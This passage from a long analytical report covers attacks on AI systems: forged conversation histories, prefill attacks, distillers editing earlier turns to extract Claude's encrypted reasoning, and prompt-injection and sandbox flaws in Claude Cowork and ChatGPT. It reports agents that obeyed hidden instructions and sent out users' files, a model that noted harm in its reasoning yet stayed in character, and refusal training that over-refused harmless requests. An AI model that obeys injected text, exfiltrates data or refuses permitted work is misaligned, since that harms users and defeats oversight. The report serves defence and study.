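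The claim about design is more durable than the counts. Microsoft said that systems that keep the conversation history on their own servers, such as ChatGPT and its own Copilot, were not susceptible. It based this on how the products work and gave no test results for either. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because a user who doesn't supply the history can't rewrite the model's replies in it. The table of vulnerable models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, o1 and o3-mini, which people could also use in ChatGPT at the time. If Microsoft is right, these models could be manipulated this way through other interfaces but not through ChatGPT.

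Microsoft proposed two remedies. The first is for the provider to sign the history. When the provider returns a reply, it uses a secret key to compute a short code from the conversation so far, and sends the code with the reply. The user's software sends the conversation and the code back with the next message. The provider then repeats the computation and rejects the request if the codes don't match. A user who changes even one word can't produce a valid new code without the key. The second is to keep at least a limited record of the conversation on the server.

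Signing would interfere with some honest uses. Developers shorten long conversations to save money, and they import conversations from other companies' models. Anthropic's rule also requires them to delete refused turns. A provider could allow some of this by signing the record again after each turn, so a developer could cut the conversation back to an earlier point and still have a valid code. The conversation would still fail the check if the developer rewrote or summarised the part that remains. Anthropic already checks for altered text before a thinking block, to prevent distillation, and has had to offer developers other ways to shorten their conversations.

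Storing conversations on the server avoids the need for codes, but the provider has to hold more of its customers' data. In November 2026 Anthropic introduced message threads, an optional version of this for the Claude API. The API keeps the conversation and the developer sends only new messages. A thread expires five minutes after its last request, and Anthropic deletes it within an hour of its last use, so developers still need their own copy of anything they want to resume later. Anthropic offers threads as a way to make requests smaller and replies faster. Developers can still send the full history instead, so threads don't prevent anyone from altering it.

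A conversation can still be harmful with either remedy in place. A signature shows only that the record hasn't changed since the provider sent it, and a user can still lead a model towards a harmful answer through a series of genuine exchanges. Microsoft therefore also recommends filtering requests and replies. An output filter checks the answer itself, so it can catch dangerous instructions however the user got the model to write them.

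When someone runs a model from downloaded weights, no provider is involved. That person controls the software that assembles the context, so they can remove a signature check or ignore a ban on prefills. Storing the conversation history on the server doesn't help either, because the server is their own machine. Any remaining protection has to be in the weights. Microsoft concluded that the problem is difficult to solve completely for open models unless developers change how a model takes in text so that it can handle cryptographic signatures. Even then, someone with the weights could try to train that requirement away.

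### Training models to refuse after a forced opening

*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) tested 50 open-weight models and configurations from six providers and found all of them vulnerable to prefilling. Several research groups have tried to train models that can still refuse after someone else has written the start of the reply.

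The most direct method is to include such cases in the training data. The developer takes a harmful request, adds the beginning of a compliant reply, and trains the model to continue with a refusal. The model learns to break off partway through an answer, which ordinary refusal examples don't include. But this training can also make models refuse more harmless requests. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) gave five open models 50 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The original models answered 92% of them on average, and the versions trained this way answered 59%. Three of the models became far more likely to refuse, while the other two were as willing to answer as before or slightly more so.

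It may be possible to make a model robust to prefilling without making it refuse more harmless requests. In *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, a model trained both to refuse harmful requests and to avoid producing harmful text became robust to prefilling early in training. Longer training did not make it refuse more harmless requests, but it did reduce the model's general abilities.

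Coalson and Hong's own method addresses a different weakness. A model represents text as long lists of numbers, and earlier research found that refusals depend heavily on one pattern in these numbers, called the refusal direction. Suppressing that pattern tends to make the model comply. Coalson and Hong call such a model "fail-open", like an electric lock that releases when the power goes out. A fail-closed model would keep refusing even if one of its mechanisms failed.

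To build one, they repeat a cycle ten times. They find a direction that the model currently relies on to refuse, block it together with all the directions from earlier rounds, and train the model to refuse harmful requests without them. They also train it to keep its answers to harmless requests close to the original ones. Each round should force the model to develop another, independent way of refusing.

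They tested the result on five models with between 2 and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). For each of 200 harmful requests, they supplied the first 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 tokens of a compliant reply and let the model continue. The share of replies that an automatic judge rated harmful, averaged over all models and lengths, fell from 49.6% to 21.7%.

Llama 3 8B accounts for about 17 of the 21.7 points in that average. Between 83.5% and 87.5% of the attempts on it still succeeded after the training. The average for the other four models is only 5 to 6%, and in three of them (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 14B) no more than 5.5% of attempts succeeded.

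The failure is striking because Llama 3 8B did best in the main part of the study, which covered attacks that change only the user's request. Those attacks succeeded against it 0.5% of the time on average, the lowest rate of the five models. A tester who ran only those attacks would have judged it the safest of the group. Coalson and Hong had not trained their models on forced openings, and they conclude that some models may also need such training.

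The method did work against repeated attempts. In a test with up to 7,200 automated variations of each request, the attack success rate fell from 98% to 14% for Llama 2 7B and from 82% to 12% for Gemma 2 2B. The method also led to fewer refusals of harmless requests than training on forced openings did, and the five models still answered about 80% of the harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. However, Coalson and Hong tested no models that reason before they answer. They caution that such models are trained differently and may refuse by different mechanisms, so the figures may not apply to these models, which now lead the field.

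*ShallowDefend* keeps the safety decision near the start of the reply, unlike training that tries to spread refusals deeper into it. It replaces the usual refusal phrase with a short written assessment of the request, followed by an explicit decision that determines how the reply continues. The differences from a model without this training are spread over the assessment, peak around the decision and then fade. The design relies on the model writing the assessment itself. A company can ensure this on its own servers by not accepting prefills, but not when people run the weights themselves.

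Someone who has the weights can also edit them to remove refusals altogether, which makes a prefill unnecessary. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) mainly addresses this kind of editing, but its training method also includes forced openings. The method uses a new opening for each request at every step, so that the model learns to refuse after many different beginnings. The paper compares the method with six other defences on eight models, using four attacks that edit the weights and one that uses prefills. The method ranked first on a score that combines low harm with reply quality.

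The combined score measures quality as well as resistance to prefilling. Brugere and colleagues included quality because a judge that looks only for harm also gives credit to a model that has started to produce gibberish or evade every question. With such a judge, a defence that damages the model's ability to continue any text sensibly can appear to stop prefilling attacks.

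## Exposed reasoning and what developers have done to hide it

Many current models write out their working before they answer. Developers call this text "reasoning", "thinking" or a "chain of thought". A product can show it in full, shorten it, encrypt it or leave it out. The choice matters for misuse because the reasoning may contain things that the answer doesn't.

### What a reasoning model writes

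*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) gives a simple definition. For a question q, the model produces a sequence

r = (s₁, s₂, …, sₖ, a)

in which each s is an intermediate step and a is the final answer. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, uses the example of finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The steps are three divisions, with remainders of 147, 21 and 0, and the answer is 21.

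Each written step makes the next one easier. Once the model has written the remainders 147 and 21, the last division is simple. A model that answers immediately has to reach 21 without any written steps. On harder tasks, the model can also try an approach, check the result and start again.

Claude's reasoning has become less visible over time. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models returned a summary. On the newest models, the summary appears only on request, and no setting returns the original text. A different model writes the summary. For agents that use tools, developers can instead request short progress notes, which tell the user what the agent has found and what it will do next. *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (2026) notes that Google's Gemini also shows summaries. Anyone who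 downloads a reasoning model's weights can read everything it writes.

Whatever the developer sees, the Claude API also sends an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which Claude may need later in the conversation. The developer's software stores this copy and sends it back with the next message. Anthropic's server decrypts it and puts the original reasoning back into the model's context.

### What a misuser could gain from it

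A model may work through a dangerous question in some detail before refusing to answer it. A filter or test that checks only the final reply will find nothing wrong, but a user who can read the reasoning has the detail anyway. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) recovered hidden reasoning from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, and some of it contained hazardous information even though the visible answer was a refusal. It's hard for outsiders to find out how common this is in commercial models because the companies hide the reasoning.

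An attacker can also learn from the reasoning why the model refused. A short refusal reveals little, but the reasoning may identify the phrase or policy that led to it, and the attacker can then reword the request. Suppose the first try has a 1% chance of success and what the attacker learns from each refusal adds one percentage point, so that the tenth try has a 10% chance. The chance of at least one success in ten tries is then 43%, compared with 9.6% if the attacker learns nothing.

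Those figures are invented, and the real effect could be far smaller. To measure it, a tester could give two groups of people the same model and the same number of attempts, and show the reasoning to only one group. Comparing a model that displays its reasoning with another that doesn't would be less informative, since the models may also differ in how readily they refuse.

The risk with the most published evidence is distillation, in which a student model trains on a teacher model's outputs. In its simplest form, the student learns to give a high probability to each token the teacher wrote. Its penalty on one example is

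−Σ log P_student(rₜ | q, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁)

where the sum has one term for each token t of the teacher's text. If the student sees only the answer to the divisor question, the sum covers little more than "21". If it also sees the reasoning, the sum covers every division, and the student learns a method as well as a result.

Anthropic has compared training a student model on full reasoning with training it on summaries. The journalist Xu Chao reports the results in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (2026), a Chinese-language article on the company's defences. A student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test that uses real software problems. A student trained on summaries solved 71.8%. It failed about 44% more tasks than the first student (28.2% instead of 19.6%), but still did well. Xu doesn't give the student's score before this training, so it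 is unclear what share of the gain was lost by using summaries.

### The reasons OpenAI and Anthropic gave

OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and showed users a summary instead of the raw reasoning. The company wanted to monitor the raw reasoning for signs of bad behaviour, such as plans to manipulate the user. It argued that monitoring works only if the model can write freely, so it could not train the model to follow its policies in the reasoning. It did not want users to see reasoning produced without that training. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage, and acknowledged that hiding the reasoning had disadvantages.

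OpenAI couldn't hide the reasoning of gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025, because anyone who runs them can read it. It advised developers not to show the raw reasoning to their users, because it may contain false or harmful statements, or information that the developer has told the model to keep out of its answer. Developers can ignore this advice, and people who run the models themselves in order to misuse them can still read the reasoning.

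Anthropic initially let users see its model's reasoning. When it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it argued that this would help people trust and check the answers and help researchers look for contradictions between a model's reasoning and its answers. It also warned that malicious users might study the reasoning to find better jailbreaks, and it left open whether later models would show their reasoning. The Claude 4 models, released three months later, came with summaries of their reasoning.

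The current guide says that summaries keep the benefits of reasoning "while preventing misuse". It doesn't specify the misuse, but Anthropic's later disclosures are mainly about distillation. The guide's reason for leaving out the summary as well is that the answer starts to appear sooner. Several recent models may also refuse a request to write out their internal reasoning as part of the answer.

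### The distillation campaigns against Claude

Distillation is a legitimate method that AI companies regularly use to make smaller versions of their own models. Anthropic uses the term "illicit distillation" for covert, large-scale campaigns to copy another company's model without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of running such campaigns. It counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

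The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could also reach. Anthropic says that single requests often looked harmless and that the pattern became clear only when coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of similar ones. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. DeepSeek and Moonshot both tried to obtain reasoning as well as answers.

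Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports much larger numbers. It attributes further campaigns to seven Chinese companies and gives totals for five of them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed | Main activity, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Collecting reasoning on programming and other long tasks to train its Qwen models |
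| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Collecting reasoning, partly from its own customers' requests |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Collecting reasoning, partly from its own customers' requests |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Collecting reasoning and cleaning it for use in training |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Replaying its own users' sessions through Claude |

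At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. Some exchanges in the table yielded no reasoning that a lab could train on. Zhipu, for example, used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected.

According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days, and its customers thought Claude's answers came from Moonshot's own Kimi model. Some of the relayed material was sensitive, including company code and working passwords.

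Anthropic attributes the campaigns to particular companies with high confidence. For the February cases it cites IP addresses, details of the requests, and in some cases confirmation from other firms that had seen the same behaviour. Outsiders can't check most of this evidence, because it consists of Anthropic's own records.

How much the campaigns helped is also uncertain. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that the benefits are very uneven. It says that a lab with no training process for some skill can gain a great deal by quickly copying data from the leading model, but that most distillation is fairly benign and consists of using a model to process and refine data the lab already has.

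### How encrypted reasoning could leak

Encryption keeps a developer from reading the reasoning, but Claude still works from the decrypted text. A model can repeat anything in its context if the surrounding text leads it to.

Anthropic later disclosed that distillers had edited the conversation that preceded an encrypted thinking block to get Claude to print the reasoning inside it. According to Anthropic, changing earlier turns had become a common and publicly documented technique for large-scale distillation. The weakness is related to client-held history, since the user's software supplies the text around the reasoning.

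Anthropic's remedy is called preserved thinking. Each thinking block now works only with the text that came before it when Claude wrote it. When a developer sends a block back, the API checks that the system prompt, the list of tools and all the earlier messages are unchanged. If they aren't, the API returns an error. Developers can choose to have the affected blocks removed instead, and Claude then answers without that reasoning.

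On some models, the reasoning also works only in the account that produced it or in a linked account, such as another one in the same organisation. If a different account sends it, the API drops the reasoning block and continues without an error. Anthropic says this rule helps protect private information if someone shares or leaks a transcript, since the reasoning is encrypted and people checking the transcript can't see what it contains. Anthropic also says the rule makes it harder for distillers to move collected transcripts to new accounts after a ban.

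| Model | Which API accounts the check covers | Reasoning tied to the account |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | All | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | Those created on or after 31 August 2026 | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 | Those created on or after 31 August 2026 | No |

Anthropic started with new accounts because it saw the most distillation there. This leaves older accounts uncovered on four of the six models, and distillers may use those too. Anthropic's September report describes distillers using access keys stolen from legitimate companies, which may have had their accounts for years.

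A third restriction applies to switching between models. Claude Fable 5.2 can read reasoning that Claude Opus 5.5 produced, but Opus 5.5 can't read Fable 5.2's. Anthropic wants to stop people from moving reasoning out of its most advanced models into less capable ones with weaker safeguards.

Preserved thinking resembles the signed histories that Microsoft proposed, but it protects only the reasoning. A developer who leaves out the thinking blocks can usually still rewrite earlier messages, including Claude's replies. The check therefore does little to stop someone from editing a conversation to get around a refusal.

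### What the check costs other developers

Most Claude users won't notice the change, because Anthropic's own apps and Claude Code handle the thinking blocks for them. It affects developers whose software changes a conversation while it is in progress. Anthropic thinks the most common case is compaction, in which the software replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary to save space and money. Other software inserts reminders into earlier messages or adds tools halfway through a task.

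Each of these edits now invalidates the later thinking blocks. If the developer lets the API drop them, the task can continue, but Claude may have to redo some of its reasoning. Anthropic warns that this can significantly increase the number of output tokens, which developers pay for, and recommends dropping blocks only as a temporary measure. It offers replacements for the most common edits, including compaction on its own servers and a way to change tools without altering earlier text, both of which are still in beta.

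Removing secrets from a conversation is also awkward. Suppose a user pastes a password into the third message and the developer deletes it after the twentieth. Anthropic tells the developer to remove every thinking block after the password first appeared, since any of them might repeat it. Claude then continues without its reasoning from those turns.

The check affects only reasoning that comes after the changed text, so a developer who deletes the latest turn, as Anthropic requires after some refusals, keeps the reasoning from earlier turns. Leaving a conversation unedited also makes replies faster and cheaper, because the API can reuse work it has already done on the unchanged text.

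### How well the defences have worked

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reported that early evidence pointed to a drop of around 90 to 99% in the data that distillers collect. Preserved thinking is only one of the measures behind that figure. Xu's article also describes classifiers that look for attempts to extract reasoning and wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of requests. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some of them less than two hours after they started.

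Accounts that keep trying now face tighter usage limits, and since 24 September Anthropic has charged for requests blocked by safeguards with a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. These distillers therefore pay for every failed attempt, whereas someone using a chat product can usually regenerate a response at no extra charge. An honest developer who sends a million harmless requests could also be charged for up to 1,000 that are wrongly blocked.

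The estimate of 90 to 99% comes from Anthropic, which designed the defences, and must be based on the extraction it can detect. If some distillers use a method it doesn't recognise, the real reduction is smaller. The range is also wide. At Alibaba's peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, a 99% cut would leave about 30,000 and a 90% cut about 300,000. Anthropic found in its own research that distillation can bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected.

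Distillers can also get model outputs from other sources. SenseTime, one of the seven companies in the September report, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Anthropic concedes that attackers can turn to other companies' less protected models, and it has urged the rest of the industry to adopt similar defences.

### Do distilled models lack safeguards?

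Anthropic's safety argument is that distillation copies a model's abilities but not the protections around them. This is true of filters, account bans and identity checks, which are separate from the model, so a student model can't learn them from its outputs. It is less clearly true of refusal training, because a student trained on refusals will learn to refuse. But a lab that wants Claude's skills has little reason to keep the refusals in its data. How safe the student is then depends mostly on what its own developer does.

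In February Anthropic wrote that distilled models were unlikely to keep the safeguards, and in September it said that the safeguards don't transfer. The September report also cites internal research in which a student model distilled from a leading model could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks, even when the training data contained little about those subjects. This result would be important because it would mean a company can't prevent the harm just by withholding answers on dangerous topics. But the report gives no figures and doesn't describe the experiment.

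The report's most detailed example is Zhipu, which tried to extract cyber skills from other companies' models before releasing its GLM 5.3 model. It first targeted Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model at the time. Fable's safeguards against cyber misuse hindered the effort, so Zhipu gave up on Fable and moved to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, which Zhipu's employees judged to be less protected. The case is good evidence that a model's safeguards limit what others can distill from it, but weaker evidence about whether the finished GLM model would help an attacker.

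Anthropic's October post says that companies have released distilled models without safeguards that match their capabilities. To test that claim, researchers would need to send the same harmful requests to distilled models and to equally capable models built without distillation. If both groups comply equally often, the missing safeguards come from the developers' general approach to safety. Distillation would still matter, because it gives those developers dangerous capabilities sooner.

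### The dispute over hiding reasoning

Companies that hide reasoning also have commercial reasons for hiding it. OpenAI listed competitive advantage among its reasons in 2024. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, supports American limits on chip exports, and cites the distillation campaigns as further support for those limits. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes the companies' concern about distillation to growing competition between the United States and China.

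A commercial motive doesn't make the safety argument wrong, but it is a reason to want independent evidence, and nearly all the published figures on the campaigns come from Anthropic. The company also has a financial reason to keep distillers as customers, since they pay for what they use. Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue, covering trillions of tokens, by turning them away, though it presumably expects to lose more if competitors can copy its models.

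When developers show only a summary of a model's reasoning, outside researchers lose a way to study whether that reasoning is faithful, meaning whether the written steps reflect what produced the answer. A typical experiment puts a hint into a question, checks whether the hint changes the answer, and then looks for any mention of it in the reasoning. A summary makes the last step unreliable, because if the hint is missing, either the original model could have left it out of its reasoning or the model that wrote the summary could have omitted it.

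Anthropic's September report describes an operator who used Claude to run fake personas on dating apps, under instructions that looked like ordinary role-play. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, including some with users who had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, Claude mentioned the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character in its reply. Someone who saw only the replies would have concluded that the model hadn't noticed the harm.

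The best argument for hiding the raw text is OpenAI's original one, that companies required to show it to every user would have a strong incentive to train it to look presentable. A model trained that way might stop writing down the things a monitor looks for. This is a reason not to show the reasoning to the public, but companies could still give it to vetted researchers under contract, who could check the companies' claims.

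Researchers without such access can still study the reasoning of open-weight models. The results may not apply to Claude or GPT, because their developers train them differently, and training affects how closely a model's written steps match what produced the answer.

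## Reported exploits of file upload and memory

File upload and memory, unlike regeneration, prefilling and exposed reasoning, can help an outsider harm the user. Much of the public evidence comes from case reports by security researchers, who find a flaw in a product, demonstrate it on their own accounts and tell the developer.

A case report can show that an attack was possible in a product people were using at the time, but not how often the attack would work or how often anyone has used it. A fix from the developer is good confirmation that the attack was possible. Researchers usually stop after one working demonstration and seldom count failed attempts. They also rarely learn whether criminals found the flaw first. The developer's logs might show this, but a theft that looks like ordinary traffic may be hard to find in them.

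A product without reports isn't necessarily safe. If a product has a serious flaw and each team that examines it has a 20% chance of finding it, there is a 51% chance that three independent teams will all miss it. ChatGPT and Claude probably appear so often in these reports partly because so many researchers examine them. Some of the companies that publish the reports, including Check Point and Forcepoint, sell security products, which gives them a commercial reason to stress the danger.

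### Hidden instructions in Claude Cowork

Claude Cowork is an Anthropic agent that can sort, summarise or analyse the files in a folder the user connects from their own computer. Anthropic released it as a research preview in January 2026. Two days later, the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated an attack on it in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. Hidden instructions in an uploaded document made Cowork send one of the user's files to the attacker's account on a service that Cowork's network restrictions treated as trusted.

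Anyone who could get a prepared document to the user, for example by posting it on a forum, could carry out the attack. In the demonstration, the stolen file was a loan estimate with financial figures and parts of social security numbers. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine (a simulated computer separate from the real one) that blocked connections to nearly every outside address. The restriction failed because a list of trusted addresses does not control whose account at those addresses receives the data.

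PromptArmor ran the main demonstration on Claude Haiku, a small model. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model, sent out customer records after a user uploaded a malicious guide while building a software tool. Choosing the stronger model was therefore not a complete defence. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* concluded that Opus 4.5 was still highly vulnerable, but PromptArmor did not report how many attempts either model resisted, so the test doesn't establish how vulnerable Opus 4.5 was.

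Anthropic knew about the weakness before it released Cowork. The researcher Johann Rehberger had found it in the Claude chat product, and according to PromptArmor, Anthropic acknowledged his report but didn't fix the flaw. Apostol (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*, dates Rehberger's report to October 2025. Apostol adds that after PromptArmor's disclosure, Anthropic confirmed plans to update the virtual machine and limit its access to sensitive files. Neither account gives a date for a fix or identifies a real victim.

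Researchers usually give a developer time to fix a flaw before they publish. PromptArmor published at once because Anthropic had already acknowledged the risk and left users to manage it. Anthropic had advised them not to give Cowork access to sensitive files and to watch for suspicious actions that might indicate prompt injection. PromptArmor agreed with the programmer Simon Willison that it is unfair to ask this of people who don't program.

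The demonstration supports that objection. The user couldn't see the instructions in the document, and Cowork never asked for approval before sending the file. The user could see the full command only by expanding an entry in Cowork's record of its work. Keeping sensitive files away from Cowork would have been safer, but Anthropic was also encouraging people to use it to organise their desktops.

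That precaution wouldn't have helped against another flaw, which researchers at Accomplish AI found later in 2026. According to the OECD's *Claude Cowork AI Escapes Sandbox, Exposes Sensitive Mac Files* (2026), a machine-written summary dated 23 July in a database of AI incidents, Cowork could leave its virtual machine on a Mac and reach files elsewhere on the computer. These included cloud credentials and SSH keys, which people use to log in to other machines. The flaw exposed around 500,000 users before Anthropic addressed it, according to the summary. That number presumably counts everyone who had a vulnerable version, whether or not they lost files.

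PromptArmor also reported a less serious problem. When Claude tried to read a text file labelled as a PDF, every later message in the same conversation produced an error. PromptArmor thought an attacker could probably use this to make a conversation unusable, but did not demonstrate such an attack.

### ChatGPT's code containers

ChatGPT can write and run code, for instance to draw a chart from an uploaded spreadsheet. It runs the code in a container, an isolated environment on OpenAI's servers, and copies the user's files into it. The isolation is supposed to keep those files away from other people and from the internet.

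An early failure of this isolation involved custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that anyone can set up and publish for others. *ChatGPT*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, explained that each user had a separate container, but all the custom GPTs a user opened shared it. A GPT made by a stranger could therefore read or overwrite files the user had given to another GPT. OpenAI fixed this in May 2024.

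Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026), published on 30 March, described a channel from the container to the public internet that OpenAI's restrictions on internet access didn't cover. Through a malicious prompt or custom GPT, an attacker could have used it to obtain the user's messages and uploaded files without the user noticing, and to run commands in the container remotely. OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the underlying problem itself. According to Security Point Break's *ChatGPT Issue Could Have Enabled Silent Data Leakage* (2026), the company had fully deployed a fix by 20 February.

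In September 2026 Check Point reported a flaw in ChatGPT that linked the containers of different accounts. All the containers could read and write to one internal service, so an attacker's session could leave a task there for a victim's session and collect the result. The victim first had to enter a prompt from the attacker or continue a conversation that the attacker had shared. ChatGPT then carried out the task with the victim's permissions while answering the victim's question as usual.

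The possible damage depended on what the victim had connected to ChatGPT. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* notes that the attacker could reach at least the conversation itself, and that each connected service, such as Google Drive or Microsoft Teams, gave the attacker access to more. In Check Point's demonstration, ChatGPT fetched email data from the victim's Gmail account and passed it to the attacker's session within a single reply. According to medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026), the only visible sign was a label next to the reply, which appeared after ChatGPT had read the data.

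OpenAI confirmed to Check Point that it had shut down the internal service, but neither article gives the exact date. TechRadar reports Check Point's warning that other companies' assistants may have the same weakness, since any assistant that runs code and holds a user's permissions could have a similar design. The concern is reasonable, but Check Point tested only ChatGPT.

Check Point also says that it demonstrated the weakness before the activity that led to the compromise of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and that both cases began with this internal service. Medianet doesn't explain how the service contributed to that compromise, and neither article identifies a ChatGPT user whose mailbox or files an attacker reached this way.

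### What Lockdown Mode switches off

An outsider can steal data by prompt injection only if the assistant has access to private data, reads text the outsider has written, and can send information out. Willison (2026) calls this combination the lethal trifecta. OpenAI designed Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting, to block the ways of sending information out.

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the setting on 13 February for organisations using plans such as ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu. The company began extending it to personal accounts on 4 June. The table draws on the June announcement and OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*.

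| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only, no live access |
| Images in replies | ChatGPT may not show them, and can't fetch them from the web |
| Deep research and agent mode | Off |
| Canvas (a workspace for documents and code) | Code can't access the network |
| File downloads by ChatGPT | Off |
| Live connections to other services | Limited or off on personal accounts; administrators decide in managed workplaces |
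| File uploads, memory and conversation sharing | Unchanged |
| Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) | Network access unchanged |

The restrictions are deterministic, so they don't depend on the model recognising an attack. If a model resists 99% of hidden instructions, an attacker who can reach 10,000 users would still expect to succeed against about 100 of them. If the software has no way to send data out, none of those successes leads to data theft. However, the user loses live search and most of the features that let ChatGPT act on other services. OpenAI therefore aimed the setting at a small group with higher security needs, such as executives, and said that most users don't need it.

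OpenAI acknowledges that with Lockdown Mode on, an instruction hidden in an uploaded file can still reach the model and cause a wrong answer. Memory also stays on, so a planted note could presumably affect a later conversation in which the user has turned the mode off. OpenAI doesn't promise that theft is impossible, and it mentions unforeseen combinations of features as a remaining risk. In the following months, researchers found two flaws of roughly that kind.

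### Two flaws in ChatGPT's HTML preview

ChatGPT can write the code for a web page and display the page inside the conversation. The code may come from a stranger, so OpenAI runs it in a sandbox, where it can't read the rest of ChatGPT or contact other sites without the user's consent. In the autumn of 2026, two research teams reported separate ways around the sandbox.

A flaw reported by Check Point bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode. A preview could open a new window that was free of the sandbox's restrictions, and content in that window could contact outside sites. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports that an attacker could have used a crafted prompt, a malicious custom GPT or a shared chat to start the attack, then stolen chat messages or shown the victim a fake ChatGPT update containing malware. In the desktop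 app, the attacker could have taken data without the victim clicking anything.

OpenAI had closed the network routes it listed, but the preview provided one that wasn't on the list. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September 2026, and the details became public in early November. According to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*, OpenAI made the change on its own servers, so users presumably didn't need to update anything. Neither report mentions a real victim.

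The second flaw gave an attacker control of the victim's signed-in session. *Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026) describes how the security company Parameter found it. A preview in a shared conversation could pass content to another ChatGPT feature on the same page, which then ran it with the victim's permissions. The victim had to open a link to the conversation while signed in, and one version of the attack needed no other click.

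Parameter confirmed that an attacker could list the victim's conversations, read one that nobody had shared, and send its contents elsewhere. OpenAI rated the report P1, a label that usually marks the most serious problems, and fixed the flaw on 26 October. Goyal published the details two days later, describing tests on a separate account but no real victims. OpenAI paid a bounty of $5,000, which Willison (2026), in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, considered rather low for such a serious flaw. The amount matters for safety because bounties are one reason people look for flaws and report them instead of selling them.

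The second fix came 38 days after the first, in the same component. Check Point told The Hacker News that the two flaws were different, so fixing one didn't fix the other. This problem is common in software security, so a fix date shows only when one known route was closed. Other routes may still be open.

| Product and feature | What the victim had to do | What an attacker could reach | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
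| Claude Cowork: uploaded documents | Upload a prepared document | Files in the connected folder | Planned in January 2026, no date given |
| ChatGPT: container with a way out to the internet | Use a malicious prompt or custom GPT | Messages and uploaded files | 20 February 2026 |
| ChatGPT: containers linked across accounts | Use a malicious prompt or shared conversation | Conversations, files and connected services | Reported in September 2026, no exact date |
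| ChatGPT: preview that could open a window | Use a malicious prompt, custom GPT or shared chat | Chat messages, or the victim's trust in a fake update | 18 September 2026 |
| ChatGPT: preview in a shared conversation | Open a link while signed in | Private conversations and control of the account | 26 October 2026 |

In all five cases, the attack reached the victim through an ordinary-looking item from another person, such as a document, a link or a custom GPT. The model's willingness to refuse harmful requests made little difference. In the Cowork and cross-account cases, the model followed instructions it should have ignored. A test of the bare model might have revealed that tendency, but not the shared internal service or the overly permissive network list. The shared-link flaw was in how the web page handled messages between its parts, which testing the model would not have revealed.

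These reports all concern outsiders, but file upload might also help a user who wants forbidden instructions, if a model refuses a request less often when it arrives in a document or picture than when the user types it. Case reports can't show whether this happens. A controlled test would send one model the same requests as typed text, as documents and as images, with the same number of tries and the same judge for each format. The testers would also have to check that the model had read the images correctly, because a harmless answer to misread text could look like a refusal. They would need to run the test with and without the product's filters, since a filter that checks only typed text would miss a request in a picture.

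### How a saved note returns

An attack through an uploaded file usually ends with the conversation, but one that changes the assistant's memory can last much longer. During a conversation, the software or the model saves information that seems useful as a note, which the software can add to the context of later conversations.

Once the product has saved a planted note, the outsider doesn't need to do anything more. Let s be the chance that the product saves a note from the outsider's text, and u the chance that the note influences any one later conversation on a related subject. If those conversations are independent and the note stays in place, the chance that it influences at least one of k conversations is:

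s × (1 − (1 − u)^k)

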